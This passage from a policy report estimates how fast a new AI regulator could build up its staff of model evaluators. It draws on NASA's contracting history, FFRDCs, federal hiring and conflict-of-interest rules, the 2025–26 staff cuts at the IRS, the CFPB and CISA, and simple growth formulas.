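| June 1967 | 35,860 | 29,267 | – |

From 1960 to 1965 the number of civil servants at NASA grew by about 28 per cent a year, though some of this may reflect the Army transfer. Contractor staff grew by about 60 per cent a year. The companies could expand so fast because they already had factories, managers and engineers from building aircraft and missiles for the armed forces. An AI regulator couldn't buy model evaluations on a comparable scale, because few organisations outside the AI laboratories do them.

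NASA's purchasing grew faster than its own staff. *The Program Management Concept* reports about 44,000 procurement actions in 1960 and almost 300,000 in 1965, a rise from roughly four to nine per civil servant. NASA coped partly by borrowing contract managers. By mid-1966 the Defense Department was administering about 1,700 NASA contracts worth $11.7 billion. TSA, which had a single contracting officer, might have benefited from similar help.

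### Keeping enough engineers to judge the work

Most NASA engineers planned missions, set technical requirements, chose companies and checked the results rather than building flight hardware. Levine argues that they could do this only because NASA's laboratories also did their own research. Von Braun thought good engineers would stay only if they could "keep in touch with the hardware and its problems".

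In 1962 a report to President Kennedy by his budget director, David Bell, set out a similar principle for the whole government. It said that full-time officials had to decide what research the government needed, who would do it, when and at what cost. It also found that contracting out had already weakened the government's own ability to do research, and recommended that agencies use their laboratories to keep up with advances in science.

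Even skilled engineers couldn't control costs under a badly written contract. In 1961 most of NASA's research contracts paid a company's costs plus a fixed fee, so the company lost nothing by overspending. NASA then began to link fees to performance. An internal study in 1964 found that the largest cost increases came from work NASA had not fully defined at the start.

NASA was weaker at making the separate parts of Apollo work together. It wanted its own headquarters group for this, but had trouble recruiting the right people and getting enough posts approved. In 1962 it asked the telephone company AT&T to set up a subsidiary, Bellcomm, to do it instead. Bellcomm cost about $91 million over ten years, and began planning for after Apollo when its original task was nearly finished.

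By the end of 1968 Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for crewed spacecraft in Houston, thought the centre had "probably been too dependent" on contractors for operations. He said it had developed almost no engineering competence in reliability and quality assurance and would need outside engineering support for several more years. He had reason to emphasise the problem, since he wanted more staff of his own. But Levine concluded that NASA had kept control of its programmes, because its engineers could anticipate problems and take over a contractor's work if necessary. Both may be right, since NASA kept the expertise it had inherited but was slow to develop skills it had bought from outside.

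Contractors' staff also change often. *Moonport* reports that annual turnover at NASA's launch site in Florida around the time of the Moon landing averaged 14 per cent among the companies responsible for rocket stages and reached 25 per cent among some support contractors. An agency doesn't have to recruit the replacements, but its experts may have to explain the same work again.

### Contracts for testing AI models

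The UK's AI taskforce used outside testers before it had many researchers of its own. Its partners in 2023 included Trail of Bits, a security company, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests whether models can act autonomously. In 2025 the EU AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in six parts. Five covered risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents.

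A US regulator couldn't count on signing such contracts quickly. The Institute for Law & AI found that choosing a supplier under the ordinary federal rules can take up to two years. A standing contract, under which an agency orders work as needed, usually takes at least several months to set up. Each order then takes a few weeks, or at most two months. Agencies can limit competition in urgent cases, but a legislature that expected a slowdown could save more time by having an existing agency set up standing contracts before the regulator opened.

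Companies that test AI models for a regulator may also want to work for the laboratories that built them. NASA had a similar problem with General Electric, which checked Apollo equipment and could have profited from building it. NASA therefore barred the company, with some exceptions, from becoming a major supplier of Apollo rockets and spacecraft. An AI regulator could forbid its contractors to work for the laboratories they test, but there are so few qualified evaluators that a strict ban might leave it with nobody to hire.

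### FFRDCs and the Energy Department's laboratories

A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) has a closer relationship with the government than an ordinary contractor. An outside body, such as the nonprofits RAND or MITRE, runs it under a renewable contract, usually of up to five years. The centre can see government and company information that most contractors can't. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and can't compete with companies for most federal work. Its employees aren't civil servants, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that an unusually high proportion already have security clearances.

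Setting up a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) can take longer than a one-year slowdown would last. NIST, the parent agency of the US AI centre, announced plans for a cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and took until September 2014 to choose MITRE to run it. A regulator in a hurry would do better to order work from an existing FFRDC.

Apart from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA mostly avoided such arrangements. James Webb, who led the agency from 1961 to 1968, worried that a centre whose only customer was NASA would depend on the agency for its survival. NASA would then have to decide whether to keep the centre going as well as judge its work. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by sharing a centre with other agencies.

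Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are also FFRDCs. Three of them, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they have staff who can legally judge whether a model reveals nuclear secrets, which most private evaluators can't do. In November 2024 the US AI centre formed a taskforce to test models for national security risks, with members from ten of the department's laboratories and from defence, health and security agencies. The centre, with a budget of $10 million, could not have employed all these experts itself.

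Other agencies normally pay the full cost of a laboratory's help, and the Energy Department must agree that the work won't interfere with its own programmes. A regulator therefore couldn't be sure of getting the people it wanted in a busy year. The laboratories also work with some of the companies the regulator would oversee. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide the laboratories with its models for scientific research. The laboratories' nuclear expertise would still be very useful, but the regulator would need to check for conflicts of interest before using them to judge a company's wider safety measures.

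### Three ways to borrow specialists

US agencies can also bring outsiders onto their own teams temporarily. The Institute for Law & AI identifies three main routes, which all avoid ordinary competitive hiring but still usually take three to six months.

| Route | Who can serve | Limits on the work | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, FFRDCs and other eligible nonprofits | Can lead projects but not supervise federal staff | Two years, with up to two more |
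| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone qualified, including company staff | Can't do regular employees' work, cover staff shortages or supervise | No fixed limit for occasional work, up to two years for work that is more than half-time |
| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the category | Depends on the category | From 60 days a year to four years in total |

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the agency and the organization lending it staff agree how to divide the cost. A university could keep paying a researcher's whole salary, with or without money from a foundation. For-profit companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can't take part. METR would probably qualify, and it could lend a former AI laboratory employee who had worked at METR for at least 90 days. Either side can end an assignment at any time.

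Experts and consultants can come from companies, and those who work for the government without pay can keep their outside salaries. But they may not do regular employees' work, which is a serious obstacle for a regulator. An AI regulator could bring in an outside evaluator before it had any of its own, but once it had hired some, it would probably have to give outsiders different tasks, such as designing a new kind of test. Agencies have used this route sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021.

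Schedule A covers jobs for which OPM considers ordinary examinations impractical. One category lets an agency fill a critical need for 30 days and extend the appointment once. Another lets university teachers work for up to 130 days a year, and a third covers fellowships and exchanges with industry for up to four years. The agency has to pay ordinary federal salaries, but OPM could create a new category for AI evaluators without asking Congress.

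Even successful fellowships have been small. Sitaraman and Eyre report that the US Digital Service, which used the fellowship category, had 215 people in January 2022. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, who also come from private industry, numbered 62 in 2020 and were spread across 25 agencies, with two or three at each. Two or three people may be enough to advise an agency on a difficult project, but not to run a programme of inspections.

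### Shares in a regulated company

Many of the people who know most about frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. US criminal law bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from playing a substantial part in a specific matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. An engineer on leave from Anthropic couldn't help decide whether Anthropic may release a model. She might also have to stay out of a decision about OpenAI, since delaying OpenAI's model could raise the value of her Anthropic shares.

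An agency can classify someone it expects to work no more than 130 days in a year as a special government employee. These employees can keep an outside salary on top of their government pay, and they face looser limits on paid teaching and writing. But the criminal ban on taking part in cases that affect their own financial interests still applies. It exempts up to $15,000 of listed shares in a company directly involved in a case, though many laboratory employees own far more.

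Selling the shares removes the problem, but an employee can't sell shares she hasn't yet earned. A permanent official who has to sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, but a special government employee can't, so someone who plans to serve for only a few weeks has a strong reason to refuse. Former officials may also never represent anyone before the government on a specific case in which they played a substantial part.

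These rules on personal conflicts of interest generally don't cover contractors' employees. The agency must check whether the contracting company has a conflict, but one of the company's evaluators might still own shares in the laboratory she is testing. A regulator's contracts should therefore forbid evaluators from owning such shares.

### The reserve-corps proposal

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps for emergencies such as the theft of a frontier model. Specialists would keep their ordinary jobs, and the government would complete their security clearances and train them together in advance. In a crisis they would serve as special government employees, with job protection similar to that of military reservists. Their employers could make up the difference between the specialists' government pay and their usual salaries.

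The institute compares possible homes for the corps but doesn't choose one. The White House could attract good people, but a new president might abandon the programme. DHS has experience of emergencies, though its reputation might put some specialists off. The AI centre understands the work best but already has too few resources.

The corps would need money and coordination before a crisis, and employers might not release their specialists during one. A laboratory whose model had caused the emergency would want to keep its best people, and its employees would have a conflict of interest if they joined the government's response. The institute recognises these difficulties but still considers the corps its most complete solution.

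The proposal is less suitable for a slowdown, when a regulator would need evaluators every week. Two hundred reservists each serving 20 days a year would provide as much work as about 18 full-time employees, and each would need to catch up on the regulator's current cases. The corps could still help with recruitment, because a reservist who later took a permanent job would already have a clearance and know some of the staff.

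### How much outside work an agency can supervise

Someone inside the agency has to specify a contractor's work, answer questions and check the results. Suppose an agency has *E* experts who spend a share *s* of their time on this, and each full-time outside worker needs a share *c* of an expert's time. The number of outside workers it can use is then

*sE*/*c*.

A regulator with 20 evaluators who spend 40 per cent of their time on contracts can use 80 outside evaluators if each outsider needs a tenth of an in-house expert's time, but only 32 if each needs a quarter. These figures are illustrative, but in both cases the number of outsiders the regulator can use is proportional to the number of experts it employs. A regulator with no experts can hire contractors but can't tell whether their work is good.

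In 1965, NASA had about 11 contractor employees for every civil servant, too many to supervise closely. It could rely on them because the companies had their own managers and NASA could test a rocket engine against a written specification. When a contractor finds no dangerous capability in an AI model, the result is harder to check, because the model may be safe or the contractor may have missed something. The regulator might have to repeat part of the test, but it could repeat less if it first tried out contractors on models with known problems.

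Supervising contractors also leaves evaluators less time to train recruits. In the example, supervision takes up the equivalent of eight of the 20 evaluators. If the regulator also hires ten recruits, and each needs a quarter of a trained person's time, it has the equivalent of 9.5 evaluators left for its own cases. Using more contractors this year may therefore slow the growth of its own staff.

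### Decisions that officials must make

US rules reserve "inherently governmental" work for officials. This covers decisions that require discretion or value judgements on the government's behalf. Contractors can run tests, collect evidence and recommend a response. At an AI regulator, officials would have to set policy, direct employees, issue orders, impose penalties and make the final decision on whether a model met the legal standard. Outside experts and consultants can't make final policy decisions either, even though they are temporary federal employees.

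Federal guidance requires agencies to have staff who can assess a contractor's advice and work out alternatives. Without such staff, an official who receives a long test report just before a deadline may simply sign off on a recommendation that nobody in the agency understands, and the contractor will in effect have made the decision.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. The European Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel can also warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. But only the Commission can order changes or fine the company.

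## When a fast-grown agency is cut back

Contractors and borrowed staff leave when their agreements end, but an agency can also lose permanent staff quickly. An agency that grows from 100 staff to 150 and then loses a third is back at 100. It must then grow by 50 per cent to recover, which takes more than two years at 20 per cent a year. Since January 2025 the IRS, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the cybersecurity agency CISA have each lost roughly a quarter to a third of their staff.

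### Probation

Most new federal employees in the competitive service spend their first year on probation. Employees hired outside it serve a similar trial period of one year for veterans with hiring preference and two years for everyone else, according to Gilbert Employment Law's *New executive order significantly modifies probationary period rules for federal employees* (2025). Specialists hired quickly through special routes can therefore remain easy to dismiss for twice as long as competitive-service employees.

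Fast growth puts a large part of an agency's staff in this position. If 10 per cent of staff leave each year and the agency grows by 50 per cent a year, 40 per cent of its staff have less than a year's service. At 15 per cent growth, only about 22 per cent do. After two years of 50 per cent growth, 64 per cent have less than two years' service.

Since 2025, an agency must also certify near the end of probation that keeping the recruit is in the public interest. The agency can consider its own needs and goals as well as the person's performance and conduct, according to Federal News Network's *OPM tees up more changes for probationary federal employees* (2025). A good evaluator could therefore lose her job because a new agency head no longer wanted evaluations. The administration argues that staff had been winning permanent status by default. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens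 Probationary Periods to Improve the Federal Service* (2025) adds that the board that hears federal employees' appeals had long recommended such a certification.

Few dismissed recruits can appeal. For dismissals since 2 September 2026, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* limits appeals to four groups of employees, mainly those in their first year in the competitive service. They can allege discrimination based on party politics or marital status or, if they were dismissed for something that happened before they were hired, procedural errors. They must prove their case and have no right to demand documents from the agency. Complaints about race or sex discrimination go to a separate body.

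### The new layoff rules

A reduction in force is the formal procedure for laying off federal staff when an agency lacks work or money, or reorganises. For decades, agencies ranked employees by type of appointment, then veteran status, then years of service, with performance ratings counting as extra years. So recent recruits were usually among the first laid off.

That order changed on 2 September 2026. Under *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), agencies rank staff mainly by their last three performance ratings, with extra points for veterans. Length of service only breaks ties. An "outstanding" rating is worth seven points and a "fully successful" rating three. If an employee has only one rating, the agency multiplies its points by three. A non-veteran with a single "outstanding" rating therefore scores 21 and ranks above a colleague with 20 years' service and three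 "fully successful" ratings, who scores 9.

The new rules therefore help strong recruits who have finished probation. Recruits still on probation are not ranked, so an agency can lay them off without comparing them with anyone, although it can also keep them while it lays off permanent staff. Permanent employees normally get 60 days' notice and can appeal to OPM, which wrote the rules, instead of to the separate appeals board.

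OPM argued that the old order of layoffs could cost an agency its best people while weaker but more senior staff stayed. The American Federation of Government Employees, the largest federal union, replied that managers could "weaponize" ratings, according to Mint's *Trump Plan Would Tie Federal Employee Layoffs to Performance* (2026). Both could be right, since a ranking by performance is only as fair as the ratings. A young agency may have particular trouble rating its staff fairly. The consumer bureau, for example, had to abandon its first rating system after three years.

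Some permanent staff are losing protection too. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) describes a new category for an estimated 50,000 posts that influence policy. People in these posts can't appeal a dismissal to the board. OPM says agencies need to be able to remove people who obstruct lawful orders. Most public comments opposed the change, and many critics feared it would politicise the civil service. President Trump has since signed an order applying it. An AI regulator's senior evaluators could fall into this category if they also helped write its rules.

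A new programme also has few established defenders. The companies it regulates know from the first month what it costs them, but the people it protects may never realise that it prevented a harm.

### The tax service loses more than it gained

The IRS had about 103,000 employees in February 2025, when the administration began dismissing probationary staff across the government. By March, the IRS had dismissed about 7,300 probationary employees and approved the resignations of another 4,100 employees, who had accepted an offer of several months' paid leave, according to the inspectors who audit the agency.

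Two federal judges ordered agencies to reinstate dismissed probationers that month. The IRS first put its own on paid leave and then told them to return in April, but higher courts suspended both judges' orders. In August 2026 the government asked an appeals court to reverse a finding that OPM had wrongfully fired 25,000 probationers across the government, arguing that OPM had acted within its authority and that the workers were "simply out of luck" (Atkins (2026), in *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*).

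Resignations and early retirements reduced the IRS's staff more than the dismissals did. By May 2025 about 25,000 people had left or agreed to leave, which would leave the agency with fewer than 78,000. Even if none of the dismissed probationary employees had returned, other departures would have accounted for more than two-thirds of the loss. The total loss was roughly 1.4 times the 18,000 or so people the IRS had gained since September 2022, and it left the agency smaller than it had been in 2021.

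The effect differed by occupation. The IRS lost 31 per cent of its revenue agents in the first wave. At that rate, the two main divisions would have lost about 2,900 of the 9,400 agents they had in September 2024, after gaining about 2,400 in the year before. The true loss may be somewhat smaller because the 31 per cent includes people the IRS later reinstated. The IRS largely spared staff it needed for the spring filing season, including many who answer telephones, and made them wait until May to resign. But their numbers had grown by only 12 per cent in the main year of hiring, so losing 11 per cent of them would cancel that growth.

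The Treasury said the cuts would undo a wasteful hiring surge under President Biden and that merging support offices would improve service. Critics expected the loss of examiners to reduce tax collection. Some of the training was wasted, because many agents hired in 2024 left before finishing it.

### The consumer bureau shrinks under an injunction

The consumer bureau began 2025 with about 1,700 employees, most of them long past probation. In February its acting director, Russell Vought, announced plans to cut 90 per cent of the staff. The employees' union sued, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily stopped the mass layoffs.

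A year later Vought asked an appeals court to let him cut the bureau from 1,174 employees to 556, a reduction of 53 per cent, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). News reports of a cut of about two-thirds are probably based on the 1,700 people employed before Vought arrived. With 556 employees, the bureau would be smaller than it was in September 2011, two months after it opened.

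In June 2026 the court sent the case back to Judge Jackson without allowing layoffs. The two sides then agreed to pause the case until the Senate confirms a director, who could keep, change or drop the plan. If nobody is confirmed by 3 January 2027, they must tell the judge whether the pause should continue, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026). The injunction stays in force during the pause.

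The injunction prevented the layoffs, but the bureau still lost about 31 per cent of its staff in little over a year, a larger share than the IRS lost. In May 2026 the bureau said it would move all remaining staff to Washington, where the lease on its headquarters had already ended six years early. In *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, Cai (2026) expected the move to cause more resignations.

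The bureau also does less of its old work than its headcount suggests. In April 2025 its leaders told staff to halve the number of examinations, and it dropped many of its lawsuits against lenders. Trump and other senior officials want to abolish the bureau, which they consider a politicised burden on business. Its defenders say weakening it helps companies at consumers' expense.

### The cyber agency tries to hire back

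CISA, which protects civilian government networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other vital services, had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. Roughly 1,000 left in the following months. About 600 of them took a buyout, and, according to an internal memo, virtually all the agency's senior officials left (IBTimes UK). *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA also dismissed probationary employees, including members of the "red teams" that imitate hackers to find weaknesses.

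By June 2026 the administration wanted to refill many of these posts. CISA planned to hire 329 people for its most urgent vacancies and to make about 180 provisional offers that month. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that CISA needed to hire about 600 people, which would take at least 12 months after the Senate confirmed a new director. Yet MeriTalk's *Mullin* reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposed to eliminate nearly 900 more positions.

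| Agency | Early 2025 | Later count | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | about 103,000 | under 78,000 after departures agreed by May 2025 | – |
| Consumer bureau | about 1,700 | 1,174 in March 2026 | Injunction still bars mass layoffs |
| CISA | about 3,300 | 2,389, reported in June 2026 | Nearly 1,000 below January 2025 |

In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance. On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). If all 200 arrived after the hiring drive began in June, the agency added about 36 a month, and hiring 600 at that pace would take over 16 months.

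Net growth seems to have been close to zero, with new hires at best making up for recent departures. At a congressional hearing on 19 November, CISA was reported to be still nearly 1,000 people short of its January 2025 level, which implies about 2,300 employees. That is no more than the 2,389 reported in June, even though most of the recruits had probably arrived by November. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and the June count was already out of date, as more staff had left during a 76-day shutdown of the department.

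### Newcomers and missions as targets

One of the two kinds of cut these agencies faced, dismissing probationers, removes the most recent arrivals regardless of what they do. Brookings argues that the 2025 dismissals, along with the closure of 18F, a small government software team, removed people the administration needed for its own plan to use more AI.

A cut aimed at an agency's mission threatens long-serving staff as well as new ones. The plan for the consumer bureau was clearly such a cut, since no agency can lose 90 per cent of its employees and keep doing the same job. The IRS dismissed newcomers first, but the Treasury's explanation shows that the growth itself was also a target.

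CISA suffered both. Trump dismissed its first director in 2020 for rejecting claims that the presidential election had been stolen, and officials later accused the agency of censorship in its work on misinformation. The administration also said it wanted CISA to focus on defending federal networks and vital infrastructure. That aim is compatible with a smaller agency, but it doesn't explain the loss of red-team members, who work on network defence.

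The US AI centre has also been exposed to both. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the centre's parent agency. Frazier thought supporters of the cuts might defend them as removing staff they considered too cautious about AI, but replied that NIST carries out policies that others set. An AI regulator would have more power than NIST, so it could expect stronger objections to cautious staff.

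### Regrowing with fewer teachers

After a cut, an agency can also grow more slowly than it did the first time, if it loses the people who train recruits. Suppose an agency with 100 experienced staff and 50 newcomers loses 50 people. Over the next year, 10 per cent of the remaining staff leave, and every two experienced people who stay train one recruit. The newcomers can work but can't yet teach. If the agency lost only newcomers in the cut, it has 90 teachers and grows from 100 to 135. If it lost only experienced staff, it has 45 teachers and grows to about 112.

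Buyouts and early retirement tend to produce the second result, because they attract people with long service or good job offers elsewhere. CISA's loss of nearly all its senior officials fits this pattern. It doesn't prove that a lack of people to teach new staff slowed the agency's return, since clearances were also an obvious obstacle.

Several people have predicted that cuts will scare off applicants. Frazier made this argument about AI experts, and Representative James Walkinshaw made it about CISA after officials had publicly criticised the agency's staff. Neither offered data. The best test would compare job acceptance rates for similar roles before and after the cuts, but no agency seems to have published those rates. Technical people will still work for the government, as roughly 500 engineers had joined the US Tech Force by November 2026. But most were early in their careers, and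 someone giving up a senior laboratory job may care more about job security.

### How the protections fared

Independent funding kept the consumer bureau out of the annual budget fight, but it didn't protect the bureau from its own head, Vought, who told the Federal Reserve in February 2025 that the bureau wouldn't request its next payment. That July, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The bureau's finance chief has since told the court that the bureau can pay its present staff indefinitely if spending grows no faster than a national index of pay costs. This is partly because so many people have left.

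Statutes protected agencies better, though slowly. The injunction has kept the bureau in existence, since only Congress can abolish it. A more specific law helped the disaster agency FEMA. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave FEMA control of its own staffing and barred the Department of Homeland Security from substantially reducing the agency's functions. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled that the department had broken these rules by directing FEMA to plan for a 50 per cent cut, a number she thought "pulled from thin air". But the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts was* (2026) reports that she ordered no specific remedy and that thousands of employees had already left.

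Unions also won some protection through lawsuits. During the 2025 government shutdown, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies received layoff notices. A judge blocked the layoffs, and a later settlement requires agencies to give unions 30 days' notice before adding layoffs to their shutdown plans, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*.

Early visible results have a mixed record of protecting agencies from cuts. Telephone service at the IRS had improved by 2023, while most of the new agents' audits were unfinished, and the first cuts fell harder on the agents than on the telephone staff. The timing of the filing season explains this difference at least as well as public appreciation of the better service. At the consumer bureau, large recoveries from lenders probably strengthened both its opponents and its supporters.

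Support from both parties didn't prevent the cuts to CISA's staff in 2025, but it may have helped reverse the policy. Members of both parties complained that the agency was too weak, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). President Trump also gave the agency new duties defending against AI-assisted attacks in June 2026, so the growing threat may have mattered more than the complaints.

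A legislature founding an AI regulator could copy the FEMA law by listing functions that no department may reduce and giving the regulator's head control of staffing. It could also set a minimum number of evaluators, which a court could check more easily than a general duty to be effective, though neither rule would stop evaluators from resigning.

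## What growth rate an AI regulator could sustain

A regulator that kept its evaluators could train more of them each year, and the growth formula roughly estimates how many. Whether that is fast enough depends on how many people the regulator needs. Published proposals differ widely on that number, partly because they cover different tasks.

### How many people it might need

The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Supervision includes demanding documents from companies, evaluating their models and ordering them to reduce risks. The AI Office's two main enforcement units had 71 people in July 2026. If the 160 covers the same jobs, these units need to grow by 20 to 27 per cent a year, depending on when in 2030 they must reach that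 size.

Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, had earlier made a far more ambitious proposal. Only about 30 of the office's 85 staff were then implementing the AI rules, and Voss wanted more than 200 within a year, nearly a sevenfold increase. The number seems instead to have risen to 71 in 19 months, or by about 72 per cent a year, though some of these people may have moved from other parts of the office.

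Other EU figures are for additional posts. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that it was seeking 53 staff to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under supervision.

Roll Call (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million a year for the US AI centre because he thought the $20 million in his bill was too little for its responsibilities. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. According to FedScoop, the centre would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. It would also certify private organisations to audit the largest developers.

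At the $200,000 per employee assumed earlier, $100 million pays for 500 people, or 250 if half the money goes on computing and contracts. The centre probably has 80 staff or fewer. From 80, it would take almost four years to reach 250 at 35 per cent annual growth, and more than six at 20 per cent. The centre may be given new duties before it has the staff for them, judging by the House Science Committee's record of amendments to the smaller bill. Members added the task of assessing AI systems that do AI research, but Obernolte withdrew his amendments on the $100 million and on hiring enough technical experts.

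*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) contains the most explicit staffing estimate. It studied auditing in nine industries and concluded that a public auditor of advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. The estimate scaled the number of government auditors in each industry to an AI industry worth $25 billion. This gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

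These results differ by up to a factor of 20, so "hundreds" is mostly a judgement, and Stein and colleagues call their estimate rough. Revenue is also a poor guide to workload, because a company can double its sales without releasing twice as many models. Stein and colleagues' estimate for a single audit may be more useful. They assume that collecting evidence about one threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If each threat took a dozen, 50 specialists could examine one model for four threats at a time.

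*Certified Safe* (2024) gives only a loose upper limit on the budget of a regulator that would have to approve frontier models before release. The US Food and Drug Administration spends $4.6 billion a year on the safety of about 30,000 medical products and 40,000 facilities, and a frontier AI regulator would hardly need as much. Companies could pay part of the cost through fees, as they do for medical products.

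A treaty verifier would instead check whether countries are using AI chips as agreed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) estimated that inspecting the most advanced chips would cost about as much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, or less. The estimate gives no staff number and doesn't cover testing AI models. Uppsala University (2026) proposed an AI treaty organisation but left its staffing for later work.

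### Evaluators, inspectors and administrators

A single growth rate for the whole regulator would hide large differences between types of staff. Evaluators test models and judge the results. Inspectors and case staff check companies' documents, visit sites and prepare decisions that can withstand a court challenge. Administrators recruit and pay staff and run the offices.

Much of enforcing the EU's rules is casework. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies must notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. Under the EU's code of practice, they also submit a safety framework and a report on each such model. Lawyers and inspectors from older regulators could learn to check most of these documents, but they would need an evaluator's help to judge whether a company had run the right tests.

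This group could plausibly grow by 40 per cent a year for two years, since the US consumer bureau grew by 46 and then 38 per cent after its first year. Administrative staff could probably grow faster, because many people can do the work and other agencies can provide payroll and recruitment services. The 60 per cent in the table is an assumption, and the starting numbers are illustrative.

| Group | Staff at the start | Yearly growth | Staff after two years |
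|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 50 | 35% | 91 |
| Inspectors and case staff | 50 | 40% | 98 |
| Administrators | 30 | 60% | 77 |
| Whole regulator | 130 | 43% | 266 |

If a fifth of the evaluators left each year instead of a tenth, growth in their number would fall to 20 per cent a year. The regulator as a whole would still grow by 38 per cent a year, so a minister who saw only the total number of staff might not notice that it was short of evaluators.

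### Projecting the number of evaluators

The growth formula is N(1 − *a*)(1 + *k*), where N is the number of trained staff, *a* is the share who leave each year, and *k* is the number of newcomers each remaining person can train. The table applies this formula to a regulator that starts with 50 evaluators and to one that receives 200 by transfer.

| Leave each year | k | Yearly growth | 50 become, after two years | Years from 50 to 500 | 200 become, after two years | Years from 200 to 500 |
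|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 35% | 91 | 7.7 | 365 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 20% | 72 | 12.6 | 288 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 5% | 55 | 47 | 221 | 19 |
| 10% | 1 | 80% | 162 | 3.9 | 648 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1 | 60% | 128 | 4.9 | 512 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 1 | 40% | 98 | 6.8 | 392 | 2.7 |

Several agencies have grown at about 35 per cent a year. The tax service's examiners grew by 34 per cent in fiscal 2024 and the consumer bureau by 38 per cent in fiscal 2013. The EU AI Office grew by about 39 per cent a year, from about 85 people in December 2024 to more than 140 in June 2026. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen confirmed the later figure in a parliamentary reply. The US audit board's growth of a little under 20 per cent a year, after its early doubling, supports a lower rate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission grew by 5 per cent a year, but that reflected its needs more than the limit on training.

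The only evidence for growth of 60 or 80 per cent a year comes from small groups. The EU's enforcement staff grew by perhaps 72 per cent a year from about 30. The UK institute's technical staff grew by about 150 per cent a year from 23, but its recruits probably needed little technical training. No agency described here has kept up such a rate with several hundred specialists.

The departure rates also have precedents. In an ordinary year, about 11 per cent of the tax service's examiners and 19 to 24 per cent of its telephone staff left. The 30 per cent rate in the third row is close to the examiners' losses in 2025, so that row's 5 per cent growth is what would result if such cuts continued every year. Nobody knows which rate fits AI evaluators. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) mentions departures from the US centre but gives no number.

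The number of evaluators a regulator starts with can matter as much as its growth rate. A regulator that began with 200 and grew by 20 per cent a year would have 288 after two years, while one that began with 50 and grew by 80 per cent a year would have 162. The smaller one would catch up almost three and a half years after they started.

Finding 200 evaluators to transfer would be very difficult. The UK institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, and the EU's safety unit has just over 40 staff across all roles. A government would have to combine teams from several agencies and national laboratories, leaving them with fewer specialists.

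The table's assumption about how soon recruits can teach is optimistic. If they can't teach until their third year, then with 10 per cent of staff leaving each year and a *k* of 0.5, growth settles at about 23 per cent a year instead of 35. The regulator then has 81 evaluators after two years and takes almost 11 years to reach 500. With the same delay and a *k* of 1, growth settles at about 46 per cent, the same as the consumer bureau's in fiscal 2012.

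A reasonable estimate is therefore that a regulator could increase its number of evaluators by 20 to 35 per cent a year for several years. Growth of 50 to 80 per cent is possible for a year or two if the regulator starts small and most of its recruits can already test models. The estimate depends heavily on *k*, which no AI body has measured. A regulator could make a better estimate after training its first two groups of recruits.

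Pour Demain's target for 2030 falls within this range. A regulator would need most of a decade to grow from 50 evaluators to 500, even with steady growth and no budget cuts.

### What a year or two would allow

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing the development of new models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed him (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). If companies followed that advice and gave governments an extra year or two, a new regulator could do much more in the second year than in the first.

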